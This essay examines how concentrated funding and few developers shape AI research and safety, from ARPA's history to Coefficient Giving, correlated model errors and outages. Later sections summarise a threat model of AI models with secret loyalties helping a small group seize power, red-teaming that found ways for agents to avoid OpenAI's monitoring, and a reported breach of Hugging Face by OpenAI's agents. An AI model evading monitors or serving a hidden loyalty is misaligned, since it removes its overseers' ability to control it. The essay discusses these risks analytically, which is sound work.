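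That reason is weaker in basic research, where whoever pays for the switch usually can't keep most of the benefit. But their standard is still useful. To show that ARPA's choices harmed AI, a critic has to show that neural networks were a workable alternative at the time, not just that they succeeded later.

### Can hardware choose the winner?

Neural networks may not have been workable on the computers of the time. Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which is much faster on a machine that does many small calculations at once. Ordinary processors worked through instructions in sequence and fetched data through a single channel. They were better suited to the logical rules of symbolic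 AI, as was LISP, the field's main programming language.

Engineers built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but several favoured logic programming. The company that made the Connection Machine, one of the best known, went bankrupt after its initial DARPA funding ran out. Suitable hardware for neural networks eventually came from the video game industry. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with four graphics processors and two ordinary cores.

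This weakens the case against ARPA, since more money for neural networks in 1965 would not have produced a modern graphics chip. Hardware also depends partly on funding. Hooker puts the cost of developing a new chip at $30 million to $80 million over two or three years, so a chip designer needs customers who will still want it several years later. For the chips that neural networks came to use, those customers were people who played games, and their purchases didn't need approval from AI funders.

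Chip designers now make chips specifically for AI, and a few very large companies buy most of them. Hooker expects this to make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that AI laboratories use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, the design behind most language models, and a rival method called text diffusion. It also acknowledges that researchers make faster progress when they concentrate on what existing machines do well.

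Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write programs for new kinds of chips before these are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them. This advice is realistic for Google, which designs both chips and models, but a PhD student who followed it would risk spending several years on programs for chips that manufacturers never make.

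### How neural networks disappeared and came back

Neural network research began with military support, including Navy money for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, but by the 1970s students could take a course in AI without hearing about neural networks. Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, two of the universities ARPA funded most heavily, and three had done their doctorates under Marvin Minsky.

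The major textbooks of the period covered only symbolic methods. Patrick Winston's textbook, the most widely adopted early one, never mentioned neural networks, although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences.

ARPA probably helped narrow AI research by giving one group so much influence. In an interview quoted in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, the expert-systems researcher Edward Feigenbaum recalled that 20 or 30 of the agency's grant holders would meet for a few days to help plan its next year or two of projects. He also said that outsiders saw an "in" group of a few leading researchers and their students. The same group therefore influenced the budget and trained the people who wrote the textbooks.

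But there were other causes. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections could not solve some simple problems. Rosenblatt died two years later. Networks with more layers could solve these problems, but most researchers did not know how to train them until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a method called backpropagation in 1986. So even a panel with no loyalty to symbolic AI might have refused to fund neural networks in 1975.

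Neural network research survived mostly outside the laboratories that ARPA had favoured, as Haigh explains in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). Rumelhart was a psychologist, and many other researchers worked in engineering schools, where they called their subject pattern recognition. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on missile defence, and Canada became the centre of the revival. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which soon became the standard one, covered neural networks in one of its 27 chapters.

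Neural networks were therefore missing from the main textbooks for about two decades, and took almost two more decades to become the leading approach. Symbolic AI lost its lead because faster chips and larger datasets changed how useful each approach was. This differs from Arthur's model, in which an approach that has locked in never loses. ARPA's choices may have lengthened the delay, but nobody can say by how many years.

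Haigh also thinks AI became more varied after the 1980s boom collapsed. Rodney Brooks at MIT built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings without first planning every movement. Others tried genetic algorithms, which improve a solution by trial and selection, or Bayesian networks, which reason with probabilities. Two general conferences had once dominated the field, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread across about a dozen conferences.

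This fits the idea that a dominant funder had been limiting variety, but the evidence is fairly weak, because a field can gain conferences simply by growing. The end of the boom also didn't immediately favour neural networks. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that by the 1990s neither neural networks nor symbolic AI was academically fashionable. DARPA was also still spending tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, so researchers had lost some easy money but still had their largest funder.

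### Why a second funder matters

A funder's preferences matter less if researchers can apply elsewhere. In the 1970s Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to build a relational database, which organises information in linked tables. Ted Codd had worked out the idea at IBM, but the company saw it as a threat to its existing database products. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research declined to fund Stonebraker because the Defense Department was already supporting other database research.

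The National Research Council reports that NSF and two other offices, one in the Air Force and one in the Navy, paid for the project instead. The resulting system, Ingres, helped make relational databases a standard technology. Two of its three sponsors were military, so what mattered was that they could decide independently. About two decades earlier, the Air Force had similarly saved Whirlwind when the Navy doubted it.

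DARPA, the largest public funder, widened the choice of technology by supporting reduced instruction set computing (RISC), a way of designing processors around a small number of simple instructions. John Cocke had invented a RISC processor at IBM, but IBM, a dominant company, narrowed the choice by making little use of it because it might have hurt sales of existing machines. DARPA then paid for university research on the idea, and David Patterson at Berkeley and John Hennessy at Stanford produced designs that Sun Microsystems and MIPS turned into products.

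Good proposals are more likely to get funded when several funders decide separately. Suppose each funder mistakenly rejects 60 percent of good proposals. With three funders that make independent mistakes, only about 22 percent of good proposals are rejected by all three. If the three rely on the same advisers, as the sponsors of machine translation did in 1966, and so make the same mistakes, the figure is 60 percent, the same as with a single funder.

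These cases can't show how often a second funder saves an idea. Historians know about Ingres and RISC because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of good ideas that every funder turned down.

Some projects also needed more money than a small funder could offer. NSF paid for early work on MIT's first time-sharing system, which connected 24 terminals by 1964. ARPA built on that work with Project MAC, whose system eventually supported 1,000 users. The project cost $25 million, which NSF could not have afforded at the time. Ten equal funders might have backed a wider range of ideas than ARPA did, but they would have had to pool their budgets to build anything on that scale.

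### Has AI research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) measured the variety of about 110,000 AI papers on arXiv. They used software to sort the words in the papers' abstracts into several hundred topics, then calculated how evenly the papers covered those topics. One of their measures was the HHI, applied to topics instead of companies. Other measures also took into account how different the topics were from one another.

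On most measures, the variety of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in about 2017. The pattern was similar in samples of 1,000 papers from each year, so the field's rapid growth does not explain it. The early rise is hard to explain if company money alone narrows research, because companies' share of AI research nearly doubled over roughly the same decade.

Klinger and colleagues also found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendation systems and graphics processors, while universities published relatively more on health and ethics. The evidence was weaker when they compared 188 organisations and adjusted for how much each one published. Company research was clearly narrower in five of the 18 estimates, and the rest showed no clear difference.

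The organisations with the narrowest range of research included MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon as well as Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. Elite universities and companies may be competing on the same few problems. Smaller universities seem to add much of the variety, perhaps because they have less reason to compete on those problems.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. They interviewed 45 people and searched about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords linked to five approaches. Papers on neural networks multiplied after 2013. The number on other approaches stayed roughly flat while the field grew quickly, so their share fell.

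The two studies can both be right, because AI research has spread to more subjects while relying more heavily on a single method. If one researcher uses a neural network to read X-rays and another uses one to translate Finnish, Klinger and colleagues would count two topics, and Koch and Peterson would count one approach.

Koch and Peterson trace this reliance partly to DARPA. In the mid-1980s the agency began to judge speech-recognition systems by their accuracy on data the researchers had not seen, a practice now called benchmarking. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system in the first contest, in 1987, and won decisively the next year.

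At first these tests made the field more open. DARPA chose the problem but not the method, and during the 1990s and 2000s several kinds of statistical model produced competitive results. The field narrowed after neural networks pulled ahead in 2012. By then researchers needed a top score to publish in the leading conferences, and the safest way to get one was to slightly improve the best existing network.

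A more recent study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), used acknowledgements to identify who funded about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022. Companies funded 4 percent of the papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022.

| Source of funding | Citations going to the ten most-cited fields | Average age of work cited | Median citations received |
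|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Companies | 77% | 4.79 years | 86 |
| Public bodies and nonprofits | 75% | 4.92 years | 44 |
| None named | 72% | 5.03 years | 10 |

Company-funded papers drew on a slightly narrower range of fields than publicly funded papers, and on slightly newer work. The range of fields differed by only two percentage points, and the age of the work by less than two months. Company-funded papers also cited one another somewhat more than other papers cited them. But publicly funded and unfunded papers showed an even stronger tendency to cite papers with the same funding status, so this is poor evidence that company money makes researchers unusually inward-looking.

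The true difference could be larger, because a paper by a company's own staff may not name a funder and would then count as unfunded. The biggest gap in the table is in citations received, which suggests that company-funded work has an unusually strong influence on other researchers. But companies may also choose to fund people whose work was already popular.

### Did researchers follow the money or the results?

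The simplest alternative explanation is that researchers adopted neural networks because they worked. The order of events supports this, since most of the large corporate investment came after Hinton's team won the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than ten percentage points. Company money therefore can't explain the original breakthrough. The winning network closely resembled one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989, but it had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000.

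Good results may explain more of what happened next. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was the easiest path because improvement was "guaranteed", while a new idea was unpredictable. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep-learning library, told them that this strategy was already giving diminishing returns. The best models have improved quickly since then, which supports the view that researchers chose the strategy because it worked.

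Good results also depend partly on how many researchers work on an approach. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that once a type of model becomes popular, more people study and tune it, and its scores improve. If a thousand teams work on one approach and ten on another, the first will probably score higher even if the two are equally promising.

Historians of physics have had a similar argument. Paul Forman (1987) claimed in *Behind Quantum Electronics* that Cold War military funding had turned American physicists away from basic understanding and towards techniques the armed forces could use, even though the physicists believed they were choosing their own problems. Daniel Kevles (1990) replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* that Forman was comparing real physics with an imagined purer version, and that the military had also paid for much fundamental research.

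Kevles's objection also applies to AI, since nobody knows what the field would have looked like with different funders. But for the same reason, nobody can show that the funding had no effect.

Two kinds of study could provide better evidence. One would follow researchers whose funding changed for reasons unrelated to their results. Peter Hart, for example, changed subjects when DARPA moved money out of robotics. If hundreds of researchers changed subjects after a cut and did not return when other money became available, that would be good evidence of a lasting effect. Another study could compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether their topics diverged over the next five years.

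A third test would give rival approaches the same computing power and number of skilled people, then compare them at several sizes. If neural networks still won easily, researchers would have had good reason to converge on them. If a neglected approach caught up, its earlier scores would mostly have reflected a lack of attention. A university could run this test with small models, but at the frontier it would cost billions of dollars, and few organisations could afford it besides the companies already committed to one approach.

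## Does AI safety research depend on one philanthropic funder?

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Outside the AI companies, the field's main funder for about a decade has been Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook.

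Coefficient Giving also funds work on malaria, farm animals and housing. Its AI grantees include Epoch AI, so some of the basic data on who owns and uses AI chips depends on its money too. Another grantee, Redwood Research, works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to get around safety measures. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving had given Redwood $36 million the previous November (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

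### How large is its share?

Nobody has a precise figure for spending on AI safety, partly because people disagree about what counts as AI safety. The Centre for Effective Altruism put total spending at about $9 million in 2017. The Centre is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find where donations do the most good. For 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grant records to estimate that the movement spent about $40 million on AI safety.

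More recent figures are much higher. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security. The essay describes funding from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of this money but gives no percentage.

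*2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50 percent, so it probably gave around $650 million in 2024. To supply half of the philanthropic money for AI safety that year, it would have had to spend $225 million to $375 million on the field, or 35 to 58 percent of everything it gave. That seems high for an organisation with more than a dozen causes, which suggests that either its share was below half or its estimate of total funding for the field is too large.

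These estimates also leave out government institutes and the AI companies' own safety teams. Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, but the total could easily exceed all the philanthropic money. Anthropic's costs other than compute were about $5.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If those costs continued at that rate and 2 percent went to safety research, that would be more than $400 million a year, close to the low estimate for all philanthropy in 2024.

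AI safety research as a whole probably doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, but research that AI companies neither fund nor supervise depends on it more. Other donors include Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Longview Philanthropy also advises donors independently, although Coefficient Giving (2025) lists it among the organisations to which it gave early support. None of them could easily replace a grant the size of Redwood's.

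### What happened when FTX collapsed

For a few months in 2022 the field seemed to have a second very large funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February. It planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). Only part of this was for AI; one grant, for example, gave $10 million to a company working on a vaccine.

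When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. The Deep Dive reported that, months later, some recipients had no money, while others feared they would have to return their grants because FTX's new managers were trying to recover money for its creditors.

The possibility of repayment made losing Future Fund support worse than an ordinary withdrawal of funding. A laboratory that lost DARPA support lost future grants but did not have to repay money it had already spent, whereas a Future Fund grantee might have to repay a salary from the previous spring. ProPublica, a news organisation, decided to return the $1.6 million it had received from a separate Bankman-Fried foundation, and it also lost the rest of a planned $5 million.

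Open Philanthropy filled some of the gap left by the Future Fund. It records $753,162 for individual Future Fund grantees who needed to change careers or find other work. That is less than half a percent of what the Future Fund had awarded, but this excludes grants to organisations, which Open Philanthropy lists separately. Five new grantmaking bodies also started within the effective altruism movement in 2023, and four of them focused on AI or the long-term future.

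A good count of closed AI safety projects is hard to find because researchers who lose a grant often take another job, and nobody announces that the project has ended.

The collapse probably also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Suppose one funder supplied 50 percent of a field's money, another supplied 25 percent, and 25 small donors supplied 1 percent each. If the second funder disappeared, the first would supply 67 percent of the remaining money without giving any more, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from 3,150 to about 4,490.

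FTX's collapse was a fairly mild test of dependence on one funder, because the Future Fund had existed for only nine months and few organisations relied on it for their whole budget. Good Ventures has supported some groups for years, and its withdrawal would be much harder to survive.

### Does the main funder set the agenda?

AI safety research depends to some extent on one philanthropic funder, and Coefficient Giving acknowledges some of the problems this creates. Good Ventures declines to fund certain work that Coefficient Giving would like to support, such as some conservative groups working on AI policy. Coefficient Giving says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

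It is inviting donors to give, and it has an interest in making the opportunities sound good. But if the estimate is even roughly right, valuable projects lack money while the main funder pays for less valuable ones.

Coefficient Giving also admits it was slow to recognise that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting such work, an example of why a second funder matters, even a much smaller one.

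Since September 2026, Coefficient Giving has also been trying to create organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This could produce useful work that nobody would otherwise have started, but it also gives the funder unusual influence, because the funder helps choose both the problems and the people who work on them.

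Another common complaint, plausible but unproven, is that applicants avoid criticising the funder. Applicants with nowhere else to apply have a reason to be careful, but it is difficult to tell whether they are silent because they are afraid or because they agree with the funder. Better evidence would come from comparing what researchers publish about Coefficient Giving when it supplies most of their budget with what they publish when it supplies little or none.

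Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, objects to large-scale philanthropy on more general grounds. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he calls it an exercise of power that deserves scrutiny, and asks why donors should get tax subsidies and so little accountability to express their own moral views. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replies that large donations differ from small ones mainly in degree, and that philanthropy can help people whom markets and elections neglect.

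Newly rich AI employees want to give effectively, quickly and without a large staff, and Reich thinks giving through organisations such as Coefficient Giving is a sensible way to do so. Reich would also like philanthropists to run experiments and then ask the public to adopt the successful ones. AI safety partly fits this model, since Redwood's early research on controlling AI systems has spread to organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute.

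### The case for an early funder

Coefficient Giving's strongest defence is that it paid for this work when hardly anyone else would. It began in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, and Berger says that caring about AI risks seemed "a lot weirder" then. Berger also says that Redwood and similar infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". This is the funder's judgment of its own work, but early estimates support it. They put the field's spending at $9 million a year, which is little enough for one billionaire to make a large difference.

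ARPA's early support for AI had a similar justification. The argument explains why one funder came to dominate the field, but it is a weaker reason for that dominance to continue after the field has grown.

Coefficient Giving has tried to bring in other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that the founders always meant its research to serve many donors. Money from donors other than Good Ventures rose from over $100 million in 2024 to over $200 million in 2025, or about a fifth of its total. But these donors gave mostly to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so they did much less to diversify AI safety funding.

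It also encourages AI safety groups to find other donors. Many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures.

A group that limits Good Ventures to half of its budget can lose more than a departing donor gave. Suppose the group has a budget of $4 million, half of it from Good Ventures. If an outside donor who gives $1 million leaves, the group has $1 million from other outside donors and can accept only $1 million from Good Ventures. Its budget falls by half, although the donor supplied only a quarter of it. The limit protects the group's independence, but it can make the group's income less stable unless the group is willing to relax the limit in an emergency.

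### Ties to the companies under study

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and had a nonvoting seat on its board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

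The transfer removes much of the personal conflict of interest, but money for causes the couple supports may still depend on Anthropic's share price. Coefficient Giving also has its own AI investments. In October 2026 it promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

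People also move between the funder and the companies. Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at Open Philanthropy, left in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). The OpenAI Foundation hired another of Berger's colleagues, Jacob Trefethen, to lead its work on disease. Such moves are hard to avoid in a small field, but a researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic may hesitate to criticize it.

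Despite these ties, Moskovitz has publicly urged Anthropic and its competitors to slow down, saying that AI "is moving too fast" in a statement the New York Times published on the day Anthropic went public. This would be an odd statement from someone protecting an investment. But a grantee cannot know how a funder will react to criticism of a company it has backed, so the conflict of interest can influence research even if the funder never acts on it.

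### Does the new money spread dependence or move it?

People made rich by AI could soon give far more than Coefficient Giving does. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI's stock market listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10 percent of that a year, they would give $37 billion annually. Reich points out that wealthy people have usually given only 1 to 1.5 percent, and 1.5 percent would be about $5.6 billion. Either sum would be spread across many causes besides AI safety.

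The OpenAI Foundation is furthest along, though most of its early grants had little to do with AI risks. It held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, mostly in OpenAI shares and warrants, according to a machine-written summary of its tax filing (产经前哨, 2026, *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？*). It gave away about $41 million that year. According to another machine-written summary (理财随手记, 2026, *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？*), $40.5 million of this went to 208 American nonprofits, mainly for community projects and wider access to AI's benefits. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else.

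The foundation has since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026. One of its programmes, AI Resilience, supports technical work on AI's risks and benefits. If a tenth of the $1 billion reached independent safety researchers, it would add a lot to the field's funding. But the foundation can appoint OpenAI's board, so a researcher who took its money to investigate OpenAI would be paid by the company's controlling owner.

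Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company plans to put another 5 percent of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will own this fund outright and that much of its safety research will stay inside the company. The fund is therefore not an obvious source of money for outside critics.

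Anthropic's staff are a more promising source, because each can choose a different cause. About half are in a donation-matching programme. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the largest donations probably haven't been made yet. Berger expects new donors to defer to organisations such as Coefficient Giving well under half the time.

The journalist Alex Shultz (2026) objects in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the listing has enriched many people who belong to effective altruism or sympathise with it. Even readers who like the movement might worry, because Coefficient Giving's founders were also sympathetic to it, and many donors who share the same ideas may turn down the same proposals.

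Funders may also lose their money at the same time. Suppose a safety group has a budget of $10 million, with $4 million from Good Ventures, $3 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $3 million from 300 Anthropic employees. By the Herfindahl-Hirschman method, it has about four effective funders. If AI companies lost 80 percent of their value and the foundation and the employees cut their giving by the same percentage, the group would lose $4.8 million, more than the $4 million it would lose if Good Ventures left.

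Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people familiar with the field how likely such a crash was within two years. One relayed Claude's estimate of 10 percent but thought the true figure was higher. Chen also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI, in which case these older funders might also have to cut back. A commenter suggested that safety funding might matter less after a crash, presumably because dangerous systems would then be further away.

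Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny of AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This describes well how the funding might grow, but it overstates the danger to existing grants. After an 80 percent fall in the value of its shares, the OpenAI Foundation would still have about $33 billion, many times the amount it approved in 2026, although it might struggle to sell shares in a falling market.

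The new donors help in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals and employees of each have little reason to discourage an investigation of the other. But a project that criticises both companies, or argues that the whole industry should slow down, is likely to have fewer supporters among people whose wealth depends on AI. For that kind of research, the new money mostly shifts researchers' dependence towards the companies they study.

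Smaller AI companies also offer grants. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits for its Tinker service to support safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers can't use these credits to pay salaries or rent computing from a competitor.

Governments could support work that no AI company would welcome, and several have set up AI safety institutes. Berger says these institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and sees philanthropy as a way to train people regulators could later hire. AI companies want to hire the same people. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, reports that 80 percent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some for the government and some for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

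## Is the public safer with few frontier developers or with many?

Safety work inside one frontier developer protects the public only from that developer's models, so the number of developers matters too. A government can inspect four developers more easily than forty, and four may feel less pressure to rush. But a failure or an abuse of power at one of four affects more people than at one of forty. These dangers would exist even if no developer ran out of money and research stayed as varied as it is now.

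### One fault, many failures

A well-documented shared failure began at Amazon's cloud business late on 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Other software finds this database through an address record. Amazon ran three copies of the automatic program that updates this record, in case one failed. One copy fell behind and wrote an old version of the record over a newer one. A second copy then deleted the old version as obsolete, which left the database with no address.

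Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them, and reconnecting them all overwhelmed it. When Amazon could start new servers again, their network settings arrived late, so an automatic health check took working equipment out of service.

Most of the trouble was in one group of data centres in Virginia, and customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could still reach those copies. The three updating programs gave less protection because they all worked on the same record. Anthropic and OpenAI now both rent from Amazon, so a similar fault could interrupt both rivals at once, and a customer who had paid for both as a precaution might lose access to both.

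Something like this may have happened on 3 September 2026, when Claude, Grok and ChatGPT began to fail within an hour and a half of one another. In *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) wrote that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports the first errors at 13:23 UTC for Claude and 13:30 for Grok.

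SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, later confirmed an outage at its compute centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Anthropic rents a SpaceX data centre in Memphis and blamed its own outage on an infrastructure problem. The two failures may well have had the same cause, though public information does not confirm it. OpenAI's failure seems less likely to have shared that cause, because it started more than an hour later and the company blamed a routing error that it fixed in about half an hour.

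Failures of a single service are far more common. Ookla, a company that collects users' reports of internet problems, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude had 39 of the 51. Part of the increase probably comes from Claude's growth, because a service with more users gets more reports of the same fault.

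ChatGPT had only two bad days in that quarter. If the two services' faults were unrelated, about one of those days would also have been a bad day for Claude, so a customer who could switch to ChatGPT would have had an alternative on nearly all of Claude's bad days. A second supplier helps a great deal, provided it doesn't run in the same data centre as the first.

### Models that make the same mistakes

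Rival models can also make the same mistake during normal operation. Economists use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, after the practice of planting a whole region with one crop, which a single disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock comparable to a crop disease.

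In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants either with its own staff or with a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm used its own staff instead, their separate ranking might correct an error in the algorithm's ranking.

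Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to an employer. Staff rank the best applicant first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. (Each swap of neighbours away from the true order makes a ranking 0.50 times as likely from the staff and 0.46 times as likely from the algorithm.) The two people hired are worth an average total of 12.41 if both firms rely on staff, but 12.36 if both use the algorithm. Yet once both use the algorithm, neither firm would switch back to staff on its own, because its hire would then be worth 6.14 on average instead of 6.18.

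The loss is only about half a percent, and it disappears once the algorithm puts the best applicant first 61 percent of the time. The theorem matters mainly for algorithms that are slightly better than the people they replace. A much better algorithm would improve decisions even if everybody used it.

With many developers, employers could choose different models, but those models might not differ much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different developers.

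Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked people at random, fewer than 1 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a random mix of models, about 20 percent got none. With one shared model, the figure would be 75 percent, because every employer would interview the same people. Variety among models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Some of the applicants who still got no interview may have been unsuitable.

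The simulation also found advantages in a shared model. When each employer could hire only one person, applicants who got offers had more offers to choose from and ended up with employers they preferred. People with time to apply everywhere also had less of an advantage. With a shared model, someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. Employers did worst with a single shared model and best with the newest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more alike than those of a random mix of models.

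Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that such measurements depend on which models and questions a study includes and how it defines independence. The 33 percent baseline, for example, assumes that all three wrong answers are equally tempting. If one of them is a common misconception, even unrelated models would often agree on it. Models clearly share many errors, but the gap between 33 and 60 percent may overstate how many of those errors come from the way developers build the models.

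### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

A small group could misuse a concentrated technology on purpose, in addition to the risk of accidents such as outages and shared errors. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

They argue that a coup has always needed many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the state running. Either group can stop a coup by refusing, but AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. A head of state could replace them with systems loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into models that a government later trusted with its weapons. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack until nobody could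 stop the group.

The weakest step in this argument is from having a strong model to controlling an army. A company's leaders cannot command soldiers, so an AI's secret loyalty to them would matter only after the armed forces had given AI control of weapons and people could not easily take that control back. Insiders who relied on better models would need a lasting lead. There is little sign of one among public models, since Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in November 2026 disappeared in about a week, although private leads may last longer. Plotters would also have to trust their own AI after removing the people who could have monitored it.

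A head of state is in a stronger position, because he or she already commands an army. Extra developers also do least to block this route, since a president who wanted loyal systems would need only one willing supplier and would be more likely to find one among twenty developers than among four. More developers give better protection against a company that builds secret loyalties into its models. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company's models control everything.

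### Outside evaluators need permission

Someone outside the company would have to search for secret loyalties as well as ordinary flaws. Anyone with an account can question a public model, but an evaluator needs the company's permission to watch a model's training or see how the company uses its models internally.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) shows what outside testing can achieve when a developer invites it. One researcher from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*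 (2026), OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

These were serious gaps, and the public learned about them because OpenAI gave the researchers access. A company with more to hide could refuse. Refusing would look worse if several rivals had already agreed, and an evaluator who works with many developers has less to lose by offending one of them. Open-weight models also help, because researchers can download and test them without asking. But they usually still can't see how the developer trained the model or what stronger models it is keeping private.

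### Anthropic and the American government

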